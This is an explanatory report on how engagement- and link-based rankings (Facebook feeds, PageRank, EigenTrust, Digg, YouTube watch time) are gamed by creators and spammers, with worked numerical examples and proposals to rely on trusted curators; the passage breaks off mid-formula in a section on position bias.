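# How ranking by engagement or revenue is gamed, and proposals to rely on trusted curators instead

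## How a feed is ranked and what gaming it means

Engagement-based ranking orders posts, videos or links mainly by how likely each user is to click on, like, comment on or keep watching them. Most large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit, order their feeds this way. Advertising pays for most of these services, so attention brings in revenue, and a high place in the feed is worth money to whoever holds it. Creators, who supply the posts in the hope of attention or pay, therefore study what raises an item's score. Some respond by making better items, but others game the ranking, which means raising an item's score without improving the item, whether or not this breaks a rule. Proposed remedies include user surveys, quality ratings, votes that count for more when opponents agree, and extra weight for the choices of curators, people or groups whose judgment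 others have reason to trust.

### From a pile of posts to an ordered feed

Meta has published a description of how Facebook ranks posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. The system first gathers every recent post the user could see, except those that moderators or classifiers have flagged. It then collects thousands of signals about each post, such as how long the user tends to look at photos, how often the user has interacted with the author, and what share of earlier viewers clicked, liked or commented. More than 100 models use these signals to predict how the user will respond to each post, with each prediction covering one kind of action. A formula combines the predictions into a single relevance score, and the system sorts the posts by score, breaking up runs from the same page. It adds advertisements and recommended posts from strangers last.

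The formula that does the combining is the value function. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, and they describe its core as a weighted sum. For user *u* and post *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ · *p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂ · *p*₂(*u*, *i*) + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability or amount of one action, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Real systems often add hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

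Suppose, as an invented example, that the sum gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and each second of viewing 0.01. A good post has a 0.10 chance of a like from a given user, a 0.01 chance of a comment, and an expected viewing time of 40 seconds, so its score is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60. A second post has little content beyond a plea for comments ("type YES if you agree"). It has a 0.05 chance of a like, a 0.06 chance of a comment, and an expected viewing time of 10 seconds. Its score is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.75, so it ranks higher than the good post.

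The platform could cut the weight on comments. The two posts tie at a weight of 7, and the good post wins at any lower weight. At a weight of 5, it leads by 0.55 to 0.45. But the creator of the begging post can then change the post. If a promise to reveal something at the end keeps viewers watching for 25 seconds instead of 10, the post scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.60 and ranks first again, though it is no more worth seeing than before. These numbers don't come from a real platform, but Facebook has also given comments far more weight than likes.

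Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that the best predictors of engagement are often plain history: how often this user has engaged with similar items, and how often other users have engaged with this one. So when a creator coaxes a comment out of one viewer, that comment also gives the model evidence that the next viewer will comment.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Meta says it ranks posts because most people have more waiting than they could get through in one session. That does not explain why engagement should determine the order. The commercial explanation is retention, meaning how many users choose to come back over weeks or years. Cunningham argues that the heads of platforms care about engagement only as a means to retention, and would give up a good deal of engagement to improve retention.

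Evidence that ranking by engagement increases use of a platform comes from experiments with chronological feeds, which show the newest post first. During the 2020 US election, researchers assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to such feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes behavior* reports that this substantially reduced users' time on the platforms and their activity. Cunningham and colleagues put the average fall in time spent over three months at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A 2018 Facebook experiment found a drop of only 3% after ten days, but time spent was still falling when the experiment ended.

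Twitter ran the longest comparison. It began ranking its timeline in 2016 and kept about 1% of users on a chronological one. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) found that the chronological group had about 38% fewer impressions a day than users with ranked timelines. An impression is one showing of one item to one user.

These figures are solid for what they measure, but they do not isolate the effect of engagement. The ranked feeds were full production systems that used quality terms and many other factors besides predicted clicks, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. On Twitter, both groups also saw advertisements and had the same moderation, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy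 sources by 70%, partly because removing the ranking also removed the penalties on those sources.

Retention is itself a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is actually wanted, and platforms pursue it through a chain of other proxies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something. The highest level is company-wide goals, such as daily active users or revenue. The second is team goals, which analysts check over six to twelve months against a holdout, a random group of users who did not get the new features. The third is decisions to launch a feature, which rest on tests of a week or two. The lowest is the predictions inside the value function, the only level used to sort posts. A creator can therefore game the ranking by changing those predictions, without affecting the company-wide goals.

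### Goodhart, Campbell, Kerr and Strathern

The general problem predates feeds. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) reprints Charles Goodhart's account of the troubled years that followed. Central banks had begun to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed what he called Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation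 and no deeper analysis.

Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording, which his entry credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, comes from her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. As quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, she next says that the more everyone expects good examination results, the less well those results distinguish between candidates. Comment counts likewise become worse at distinguishing between posts once every post asks for comments.

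The psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion and, according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes beyond Goodhart's law by claiming that the activity being measured is damaged along with the number. Campbell's clearest case was a school experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test. They taught the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they replied that they had raised scores on that test, which was the agreed goal.

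Steven Kerr's 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* examines the same problem from the side of whoever sets the reward. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. Kerr's explanation doesn't assume that anyone cheats, since people mostly do what is rewarded. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. The same may be true of a platform that must satisfy both advertisers and readers, even if the arrangement serves readers poorly.

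### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that go by the name "Goodhart's law". In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal *G*, can see only a measure *M*, and keeps whatever has *M* above some threshold. On a feed, the platform is the regulator, *G* is what a post is worth to the user, *M* is the post's score, and the threshold is the point where people stop scrolling.

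**Regressional.** Suppose *M* equals *G* plus random noise. Picking posts with a high *M* then favors both high worth and lucky noise. If worth and noise are normally distributed with the same spread, a post that scores two units above average is, on average, only one unit better than average. Likes are noisy in this way, since someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the dress. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with basketball players picked by height alone, and calls it the easiest of the four to beat because statistics can correct the overestimate. Both are right, because if every post's measurements are equally noisy, the correction shrinks all the scores alike without changing the order of the feed. The harm depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's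 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors are heavy-tailed enough, score and worth move in opposite directions among the top scorers.

**Extremal.** A relationship that holds among ordinary posts may fail among extreme ones. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, compared posts' reach with users' ratings of whether they were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, "good" ratings were rarer than average and "bad" ratings more common. Independent noise alone cannot produce this, because it can pull the top posts back towards the average but not below it. The result may, however, reflect which posts were shown, since users can rate only what they have seen. Cunningham points out that a system that penalises low quality will rarely show posts that are both poor and dull, and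 that alone can make engaging posts look worse than the rest.

**Causal** failures occur when the platform's own action breaks the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. Suppose, as an invented example, that users who comment a lot also return a lot because both habits come from having friends on the service. If the platform adds a button that posts a ready-made reply, comments rise, but nobody returns more often because nobody has gained friends. Platforms risk this mistake when they choose weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that hidden differences between users distort estimates from ordinary usage data, and that clean experiments are so large and slow that a platform can try only a few combinations of weights.

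In the **adversarial** variant, other people act on the measure for their own ends. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. This variant is the closest to Campbell's law. Manheim and Garrabrant add a special case, the cobra effect, named after a story, which may be untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In this case the regulator creates the adversary by offering a reward, as a platform does when it pays by the view.

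### A bad fit and a gamed one

Only the adversarial variant requires someone to manipulate the ranking deliberately. The others can spoil a ranking even if no creator has heard of the score. This kind of failure, called misfit, is worth distinguishing from gaming.

Cunningham argues that misfit arises because engagement records a first reaction. That reaction is most of what there is to judge in a joke or a picture, but not in a factual claim, because a false claim can be just as intriguing as a true one. He compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill the shops with handsome, bland apples. Some experimental evidence also points to misfit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube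 for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms, so a score built on time would tend to favour toxic posts, whatever the people posting them intended. Cunningham, commenting on a 2023 version, found the estimated effect on Facebook suspiciously large and was not persuaded that uneven dropout from the experiment could be ruled out, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

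Gaming begins when someone chooses what to publish with the score in mind. In a small model of this, also by Cunningham, honest publishers run their most clickable true headlines, and dishonest ones run their most clickable headlines, true or not. Readers grow wary but cannot tell the two apart. In equilibrium, headlines below a certain level of appeal are all true, and above it the share of false ones rises with appeal. If the two groups publish equally many headlines, half of those with twice that level of appeal are false.

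The difference affects how a platform can fix its ranking. A platform can find misfit by studying the posts it already has, and may be able to fix it with better predictions or a new term in the value function. The same study can mislead a platform trying to prevent gaming, because a signal that separated good posts from bad last year did so when nobody had a reason to fake it. Campbell made a similar point about school tests, which he thought might well be good indicators as long as teachers were teaching normally. The chronological-feed experiments do not help with gaming, because they measured effects only on viewers, and both groups saw posts from the same pool, much of it written by people with the ranked feed in mind.

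## Links, votes and trusted seeds, 1998–2011

People gamed web search rankings before they gamed social feeds. In the web's early years, a link was a fair sign that one page's author thought another page worth visiting, since hardly anyone had a reason to fake one. Once search engines began ranking pages by their links, site owners began manufacturing links to rank higher. One response, published in 2004, was to have experts vet a few sites and then extend trust through links to other sites. It was an early, very large-scale trial of using trusted curators to repair a gamed ranking.

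### PageRank and link farms

PageRank is the method that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described with two Stanford colleagues in 1998. It treats a link as an endorsement and weights it by the endorser's own rank. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page *p* as

*r*(*p*) = α · Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α) · 1/*N*

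The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*. Each *q* passes on a fraction α of its score, usually 0.85, split equally among the ω(*q*) pages it links to. The last term adds the same small amount to the score of each of the *N* pages on the web. The score can also be read as the share of time a random surfer would spend on the page if, at each step, the surfer followed a link with probability α and otherwise jumped to any page at random.

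Spammers can raise a page's PageRank with a link farm, a set of pages made to link to one target. PageRank gives every page a small minimum score, even if nobody links to it, so anyone who can easily make many pages can use their links to pass these scores to the target. Many people had thought PageRank would be hard to spam, because changing a few links in one corner of the web barely moves the scores.

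In an invented web of five pages, A and B are honest pages that link to each other. S is a shop whose owner has made two helper pages, H1 and H2, which each exchange links with S. These three pages form a link farm, and no outside page links to them. With α set at 0.8 to keep the numbers round, A and B score 0.20 each, and S ranks first with 0.29. If the owner adds five more helpers, S rises to 0.37 and the two honest pages fall to 0.10 each.

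High placement was worth the effort because, as *Topical TrustRank* (2006) notes, searchers mostly view only the first screen of results, typically ten. Businesses could also pay for links on other people's sites, which might already have some rank. The best-known case is the American department store J.C. Penney. In *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011), David Segal of *The New York Times* reported that the store had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An analyst working with the newspaper found about two thousand pages with links to the store, many of them on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Google by then used many signals besides links and had been fighting link spam for years, but it demoted the store, by hand, only after a reporter called. J.C. Penney denied any knowledge of the links and dismissed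 its search consultants.

### TrustRank: passing on the judgment of a few experts

Search companies already employed people to find spam and remove it from the index, but this was slow and expensive. Gyöngyi and his colleagues wanted to get more out of each expert judgment. They relied on what they called approximate isolation, which means that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since their authors have little reason to. Spam pages often link to good pages, so a link is informative mainly when it comes from a page already known to be good.

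TrustRank begins with a list of pages worth checking. An expert marks each as good or bad, and the good ones become the trusted seed. The algorithm then computes a trust score for every page on the web from the equation

*t* = α*Tt* + (1 − α)*d*

*t* is the list of trust scores, and *T* is a table of links whose entry for pages *p* and *q* is 1/ω(*q*) if *q* links to *p*, and zero otherwise. *d* divides the whole allowance among the good seeds and gives every other page zero. Only *d* differs from PageRank, which gives every page 1/*N*. In practice, the computer starts with *t* = *d* and applies the right-hand side about 20 times, until the order of the pages settles.

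Each link multiplies the trust passed along it by α, a factor below 1, because a page five links from a seed is less certain to be trustworthy than a page one link away. A page with many links also splits its trust among them, on the assumption that people who put hundreds of links on a page choose each one less carefully.

Suppose an expert has approved only page A in the five-page web. The farm now scores zero, however many helpers it has, because no path leads from A to the farm.

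| Page | PageRank | Trust, farm isolated | Trust, after B links to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| S (shop) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.26 |
| H1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 |
| H2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column shows what happens if B is a message board and the shop's owner posts a comment there with a link to S. That one link lifts S above B. B gives S only 0.094 directly, which is half of B's trust after the loss of a fifth. But S passes its trust to the helpers and they pass it back, with a loss of a fifth each way, and this repeated exchange raises S's total to 0.094 ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0.26. One helper would work as well as two hundred, since helpers no longer have allowances of their own.

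Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledged such leaks. In their seven-page example, a bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, slightly more than one good page, which scored 0.12. Another good page scored zero because no page linked to it. Besides unmoderated message boards, they describe the honey pot, in which a spammer posts something useful, such as a copy of some Unix manuals, with hidden links to spam pages, and people link to the manuals in good faith.

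### The AltaVista test

The trial used the several billion pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. To find sites from which trust would spread to many others, the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed, so that a site scored well if many others could be reached from it. Spam was heavily over-represented at the top of this list. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a catalogue of the web edited by volunteers, so their copies linked to a vast number of sites.

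The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped every one missing from the major web directories, which left about 7,900. In effect, the directories' human editors did the first round of vetting. The researchers then examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable body, such as a government office, a university or a company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate soon.

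For the test, Gyöngyi and his colleagues sorted all sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had 5 million. The researchers drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi judged them himself, having learned how by watching search companies' experts. Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

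Nearly a fifth of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached half in the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers ranked sites by trust instead and divided the list into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were.

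The gain was concentrated in the very highest trust groups. Across the top ten groups together, 86% of the sampled sites were good, against 82% in the whole sample, and these groups held only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of zero, whether good or bad. A search engine could not solve this problem by listing only what the experts had approved. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) points out that certifying every honest page costs too much, and that giving rank to only a few pages would distort the results.

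Spammers had designed the spam in AltaVista's index to beat the rankings of 2003, and nobody had yet tried to get links from these 178 seed sites. The test therefore could not show how long a vetted seed set would keep working once spammers adapted.

### EigenTrust and attackers who adapt

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) had gone further on that point a year earlier, though only in simulation. It applied the same idea to file sharing, where users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another. Some peers were flooding these networks with fake or broken files. Under EigenTrust, each peer rates every other peer by the number of good downloads it has had from that peer minus the number of bad ones. The system scales each peer's ratings to add up to one, so that no peer gains influence by reporting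 huge numbers. It then computes trust by a formula of the same form as TrustRank's, with ratings in place of links and a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, in place of the seed.

In one simulation, 40% of the peers were malicious and gave one another top ratings. When peers chose download sources at random, about 87% of downloads were bad. With EigenTrust the figure was about 10%, and much of that came from honest peers' mistakes. The pre-trusted peers were essential, because without them the malicious peers' ratings of one another sharply raised their scores.

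The attackers did better when they divided the work. One group, the "spies", supplied only good files, so nobody had grounds to rate them down. They used the trust they earned to vouch for a second group, which supplied only bad files. This way the attackers needed about 400 good uploads to produce 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good files with bad.

EigenTrust had another weakness. It reserved a tenth of downloads for peers with no trust, so that newcomers could earn some. In a Sybil attack, one attacker with thousands of fake identities could fill that pool with bad files and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and his colleagues proposed making identities harder to create, for instance by requiring each new user to solve a puzzle that computers could not. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes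 the vulnerability of such networks to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

### What Cheng and Friedman proved

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that when accounts are easy to create, no formula can make fake ones useless without someone deciding whom to trust. The result depends on exact conditions, which Loiseau sets out in his lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016).

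Accounts in a fixed network report how much they trust each other, and a function turns those reports into scores. An attacker may create extra accounts, link them in any pattern, and divide the trust received from others among these accounts, as long as the total does not grow. A function is *symmetric* if an account's score depends only on its position in the network, not on its name. It is *rank-sybilproof* if nobody can use fake accounts to catch up with an account that used to rank higher. The theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except trivial ones such as a function that gives every account the same score. This holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

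An attacker who can create unlimited fake accounts can copy the entire network, including every link. Each real account then has a copy in exactly the same position, and a symmetric function must give both the same score. The attacker's copy of the top account therefore ties for first place. PageRank is symmetric, so no adjustment that keeps it symmetric can eliminate its vulnerability to link farms.

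Functions that measure trust from a chosen starting account are not symmetric, and some of them resist fake accounts. PathRank ranks accounts by the length of the shortest path of trust from the starting account. A fake connected only through the attacker's account is further away than the attacker, so it cannot score better. Another function treats each report of trust as a pipe of limited width and scores each account by how much could flow to it from the starting account. No fake can score above the attacker's original score, though Loiseau notes that this method is not rank-sybilproof, meaning that fakes can still improve the attacker's rank.

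A trusted starting point does not by itself prevent manipulation. Under TrustRank, the shop in the five-page web still used its helpers to overtake B. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, proved that when scores of TrustRank's kind start from a single account, the best attack is to stop endorsing anyone else and add one fake account in a loop. They proposed scoring an account by the chance that a random walk from the starting point *ever* reaches it before the walk ends, instead of by the time the walk spends there. Sending the walk round a loop after it arrives then gains nothing. In the five-page web, after the comment is posted, the link from B would still raise S's score, but S would score 0.47 with or without helpers, and B would stay ahead with 0.80.

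An attacker can still benefit from fake accounts under a function that passes Cheng and Friedman's test, because the test checks each fake separately. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, instead add up the scores of all an attacker's accounts. The flow method fails by that measure because, although no fake outscores the original account, an attacker can create any number of fakes with decent scores. On a feed, the attacker could use a thousand moderately trusted accounts to promote posts. Resistance to fake accounts can also reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, when nobody cheats, flow and shortest-path scores are worse than PageRank at telling good accounts from bad.

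The theorem offers limited support for relying on curators. If accounts are free to create and scores depend only on who trusts whom, a ranking can resist fake accounts only by treating some account as special. A group of trusted curators is one way to do that, but the theorem doesn't address whether they have good judgment. PathRank would resist fake accounts just as well if it started from a spammer or someone with poor judgment. A system can also use each user as their own starting point instead of an expert, as in EigenKarma, a later scheme for social feeds. If a platform charges for accounts or checks identities, the theorem's conditions no longer hold, and the platform may not need a special account at all.

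All of this concerns fake accounts. Real people can also sell or trade their endorsements, and the theorem gives no protection against that.

### Vote rings on Digg

Digg, a news site founded in 2004, let users submit links and gave each account one vote per link. Links that quickly gathered enough votes appeared on the front page. By 2006 users were complaining that a small circle of heavy submitters dominated the front page by voting for one another's links. That September Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the ranking would take account of how diverse a story's voters were, so that a story backed by the usual group would need more votes.

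Votes were soon for sale as well. For *I Bought Votes on Digg* (2007), the journalist Annalee Newitz set up a deliberately pointless blog and paid a service that hired Digg users to vote for it. The blog reached the front page. In 2010 the news site AlterNet reported that a group of conservative users, the Digg Patriots, had used a mailing list to coordinate unpaid votes against stories they considered too liberal.

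A perfect defence against fake accounts would not have stopped hired voters who each used their own account. Ranking by trust from a few chosen users might have helped if those users did not trust members of the ring. But ring members can earn trust, as EigenTrust's spies did, by voting sensibly most of the time and selling only an occasional vote.

Rose's remedy works differently. It discounts votes from people who habitually vote together, whether or not anyone trusts them, so it also discounts the votes of friends who simply like the same things. Gyöngyi and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with websites that keep linking to each other. Such a cluster may be a conspiracy or a set of useful relationships, and one can seldom tell which from the links alone.

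## YouTube from clicks to watch time, 2012–2019

Digg's rings had to organise or buy votes, but a YouTube creator could collect clicks from strangers with a misleading thumbnail. In 2012 YouTube began to give more weight to how long people watched. It later began to penalise some kinds of video and to predict how viewers would rate what they saw.

### Clicks and the reply girls

Until March 2012, YouTube suggested videos on its homepage and beside the player based on how many clicks they received, according to YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). Its engineers had trained a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that they then noticed that someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of the knockout punch and find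 a man in his living room talking about it. A viewer who watched the start of four such videos before finding the fight produced five views, instead of the one view they would have produced by finding it at once.

The best-known case from this period is the "reply girls" of early 2012. YouTube let users post a video as a response to another video, and a handful of women posted large numbers of responses to popular videos. They copied the popular videos' tags, the keywords describing a video's subject, so that YouTube would suggest their responses next to the originals. Their thumbnails showed cleavage, which drew clicks, and the videos had almost no content. The method exploited YouTube's use of tags as a proxy for relevance and clicks as a proxy for interest. Eördögh (2012) reported in The Daily Dot that March that YouTube planned to treat the responses as spam.

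### The change of March 2012

On 15 March, YouTube introduced a broader change that it had been working on since the previous year. Time watched became the leading signal for suggested videos, though clicks still counted. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director in charge, told WNYC Studios that the change was like a shop recommending the camera that buyers still like after using it instead of the one that most people buy.

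In an August 2012 post, YouTube said its system favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including time spent on the next video and those watched after it. Later that year, YouTube applied watch time to search results as well.

Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people kept visiting and that watch time rose significantly. These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, and they show existing visitors watching more. Cunningham and colleagues credit the change with a long-term rise in retention, but they cite a 2021 post that Goodrow wrote for YouTube, which reports only the fall in views.

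The change hurt some people who had been gaming clicks. One creator called Goodrow to say he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow recalled that the videos were misleading. But the reply girls did not disappear at once. By May, Eördögh was reporting that they were back and had found ways to manipulate the new system.

YouTube argued in August 2012 that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. Longer viewing also left room for more advertisements. Later that year, its leaders set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level then. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog essay that draws on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. Watch time was now both a factor in the ranking and the goal for the whole company,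 so meeting the goal could not show whether the extra hours were worth anything to viewers.

### Longer videos and more advertisements

Creators began to adapt within months. In the August post, YouTube reported that some were shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, while others were making videos longer to collect more watch time. YouTube warned that neither trick was sure to work, because a comedy sketch that drags on loses its audience.

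Some creators gained from the switch to watch time without gaming the ranking in this report's sense. Tubefilter's *20 years of YouTube* (2025) calls the change "a godsend" for people who already uploaded hours of video-game play, and the Swedish gamer PewDiePie may have gained most. Viewers who wanted to watch for hours could now find such videos more easily.

A rule about advertising gave creators a separate reason to make videos longer. At the time, YouTube allowed one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Few creators knew this until late 2015, when YouTube introduced a tool for placing the breaks. Kerkhof (2019), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the tool's arrival to study how German creators responded to the rule. Her main sample contained 10,599 channels that carried advertisements and whose typical video had previously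 run less than ten minutes. After the tool appeared, 2,513 of them raised the share of their videos lasting ten to fourteen minutes by at least five percentage points. Among channels whose videos had already been fairly close to ten minutes, lengths began to bunch just above that threshold. Channels without advertisements showed no such change.

The ten-minute threshold applied to advertising, so the bunching is strong evidence that creators stretched videos for money, but little evidence of how they responded to the ranking. It also doesn't prove that the extra minutes were padding. Kerkhof found that creators who gained the option of adding more ad breaks became about 20 percentage points less likely to cover the most popular subjects. Her explanation is that viewers annoyed by ads can easily switch to a rival if many channels cover the same subject. But she also found that videos with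 more breaks received more views and fewer likes per view. Viewers may have liked them less often because the videos were worse or because the interruptions irritated them.

In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* (2018), the comedian Cody Ko gave both motives, saying that the algorithm favored longer videos and that he could put several advertisements in them. His videos had grown from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. He also said that longer videos held viewers better because they had room for more jokes. The production company Fine Brothers Entertainment studied when viewers left its 11-minute videos and moved the advertisement from around the seventh or eighth minute to the fifth or sixth, when more people would watch it. ETCentric's *YouTube Creators Increasing Revenue with Longer Videos* (2019) reports that one creator found her videos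 of over ten minutes earned three times as much as her shorter ones. The clearest description of padding is in a VideoNuze article, which describes beauty creators turning a five-minute tutorial into a half-hour video.

Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, could add watch time without the viewer choosing to watch more. The evidence that creators exploited it is much weaker. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom the blog essay quotes, watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign and found YouTube recommending and autoplaying white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. This is one person's experience, and it does not show that anyone designed those videos to follow the rallies.

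Children's videos raised a similar problem, since a small child may keep watching whatever comes next. Goodrow later wrote that by 2016 YouTube had begun predicting which videos showed minors in risky situations and removing those videos from recommendations. A MediaPost column on Bloomberg's reporting mentions a channel with millions of subscribers that showed young girls in pain and vomiting. This example shows that a channel could attract a huge audience with such material, but not how many children's videos people were mass-producing to gain watch time.

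### Demoting tabloid videos

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist, tabloid-style videos on users' homepages and began to demote them. Its ranking now reflected a judgement about the kind of video as well as measures of what viewers did.

There are two accounts of the result. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Goodrow's remarks in Doerr's book, report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and risen above that of a holdout still on the old ranking. In his 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, and he did not mention an early loss. Watch time ended higher in both accounts, but the timing and size of the gain are uncertain.

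If the earlier account is right, a normal launch test of one or two weeks could have led YouTube to reject a change that raised its main measure within three months. Lurid videos may attract clicks today but lead viewers to use the site less later, though the reported figures do not establish this.

The test also used watch time to judge the demotion, so it did not directly measure whether viewers valued the videos that replaced the tabloid ones. Like the chronological-feed experiments, it compared only viewers, so it could not show whether the tabloid videos' creators gave up or learned to get past the classifier that labelled videos as tabloid.

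### From minutes to predicted ratings

YouTube could not tell from watch time whether viewers thought their time was well spent, so it asked some of them to rate a video from one to five stars. It counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer such surveys, so YouTube used the answers it received to train a model that predicted everyone else's. It tested the model's predictions against real answers it had left out of the training.

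In January 2019, YouTube described its use of surveys, likes and dislikes as a response to clickbait, meaning titles and thumbnails that promise more than the video delivers. That April, Fortune (2019) carried a report that YouTube was developing an internal measure called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google engineers combined the signals used to choose the videos listed beside the player. Simpler programs first pick a few hundred candidates from the whole site. A neural network then makes several predictions about each candidate. The engagement predictions cover clicks and time spent watching, and the satisfaction predictions cover likes, star ratings and dismissals, in which a user tells YouTube to remove a suggestion.

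The network contains several smaller networks, called experts, which all the predictions share. For each prediction, another component sets the weight of each expert, so that learning to predict clicks interferes less with learning to predict ratings. In a live test, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a smaller network of the older design. Enlarging the older design to the same size raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, respectively, so the experts account for only part of the gain.

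The system multiplies the predictions together, with weights that engineers set by hand. In a product of this kind, each weight usually acts as an exponent:

score = *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × …

A very low value for any one prediction pulls down the whole score, whereas in a weighted sum a high value elsewhere can make up for it. In an invented example, three videos compete and every weight is 1. The first has an accurate title, a 0.10 chance of a click, six minutes of expected viewing after a click and a predicted rating of 4 stars. The second has a false title, with values of 0.25, half a minute and 1.5 stars. The third is the first video with an exaggerated title, and its values are 0.20, five minutes and 3.5 stars.

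| Title | Clicks only | Clicks × minutes | Clicks × minutes × stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| False | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Exaggerated | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

The false title ranks first when only clicks count, but last once minutes count. The exaggerated title then ranks first, and adding the ratings only narrows its lead. The accurate title ranks first only if the engineers raise the weight on ratings to about 4.

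### Correcting for position on the page

People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. If a system learns from those clicks, it may conclude that the top video is the best one, put it at the top again and collect more clicks. Zhao and colleagues tried to break this loop by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a click, it has the form

logit(*p*) = *u* + *b*

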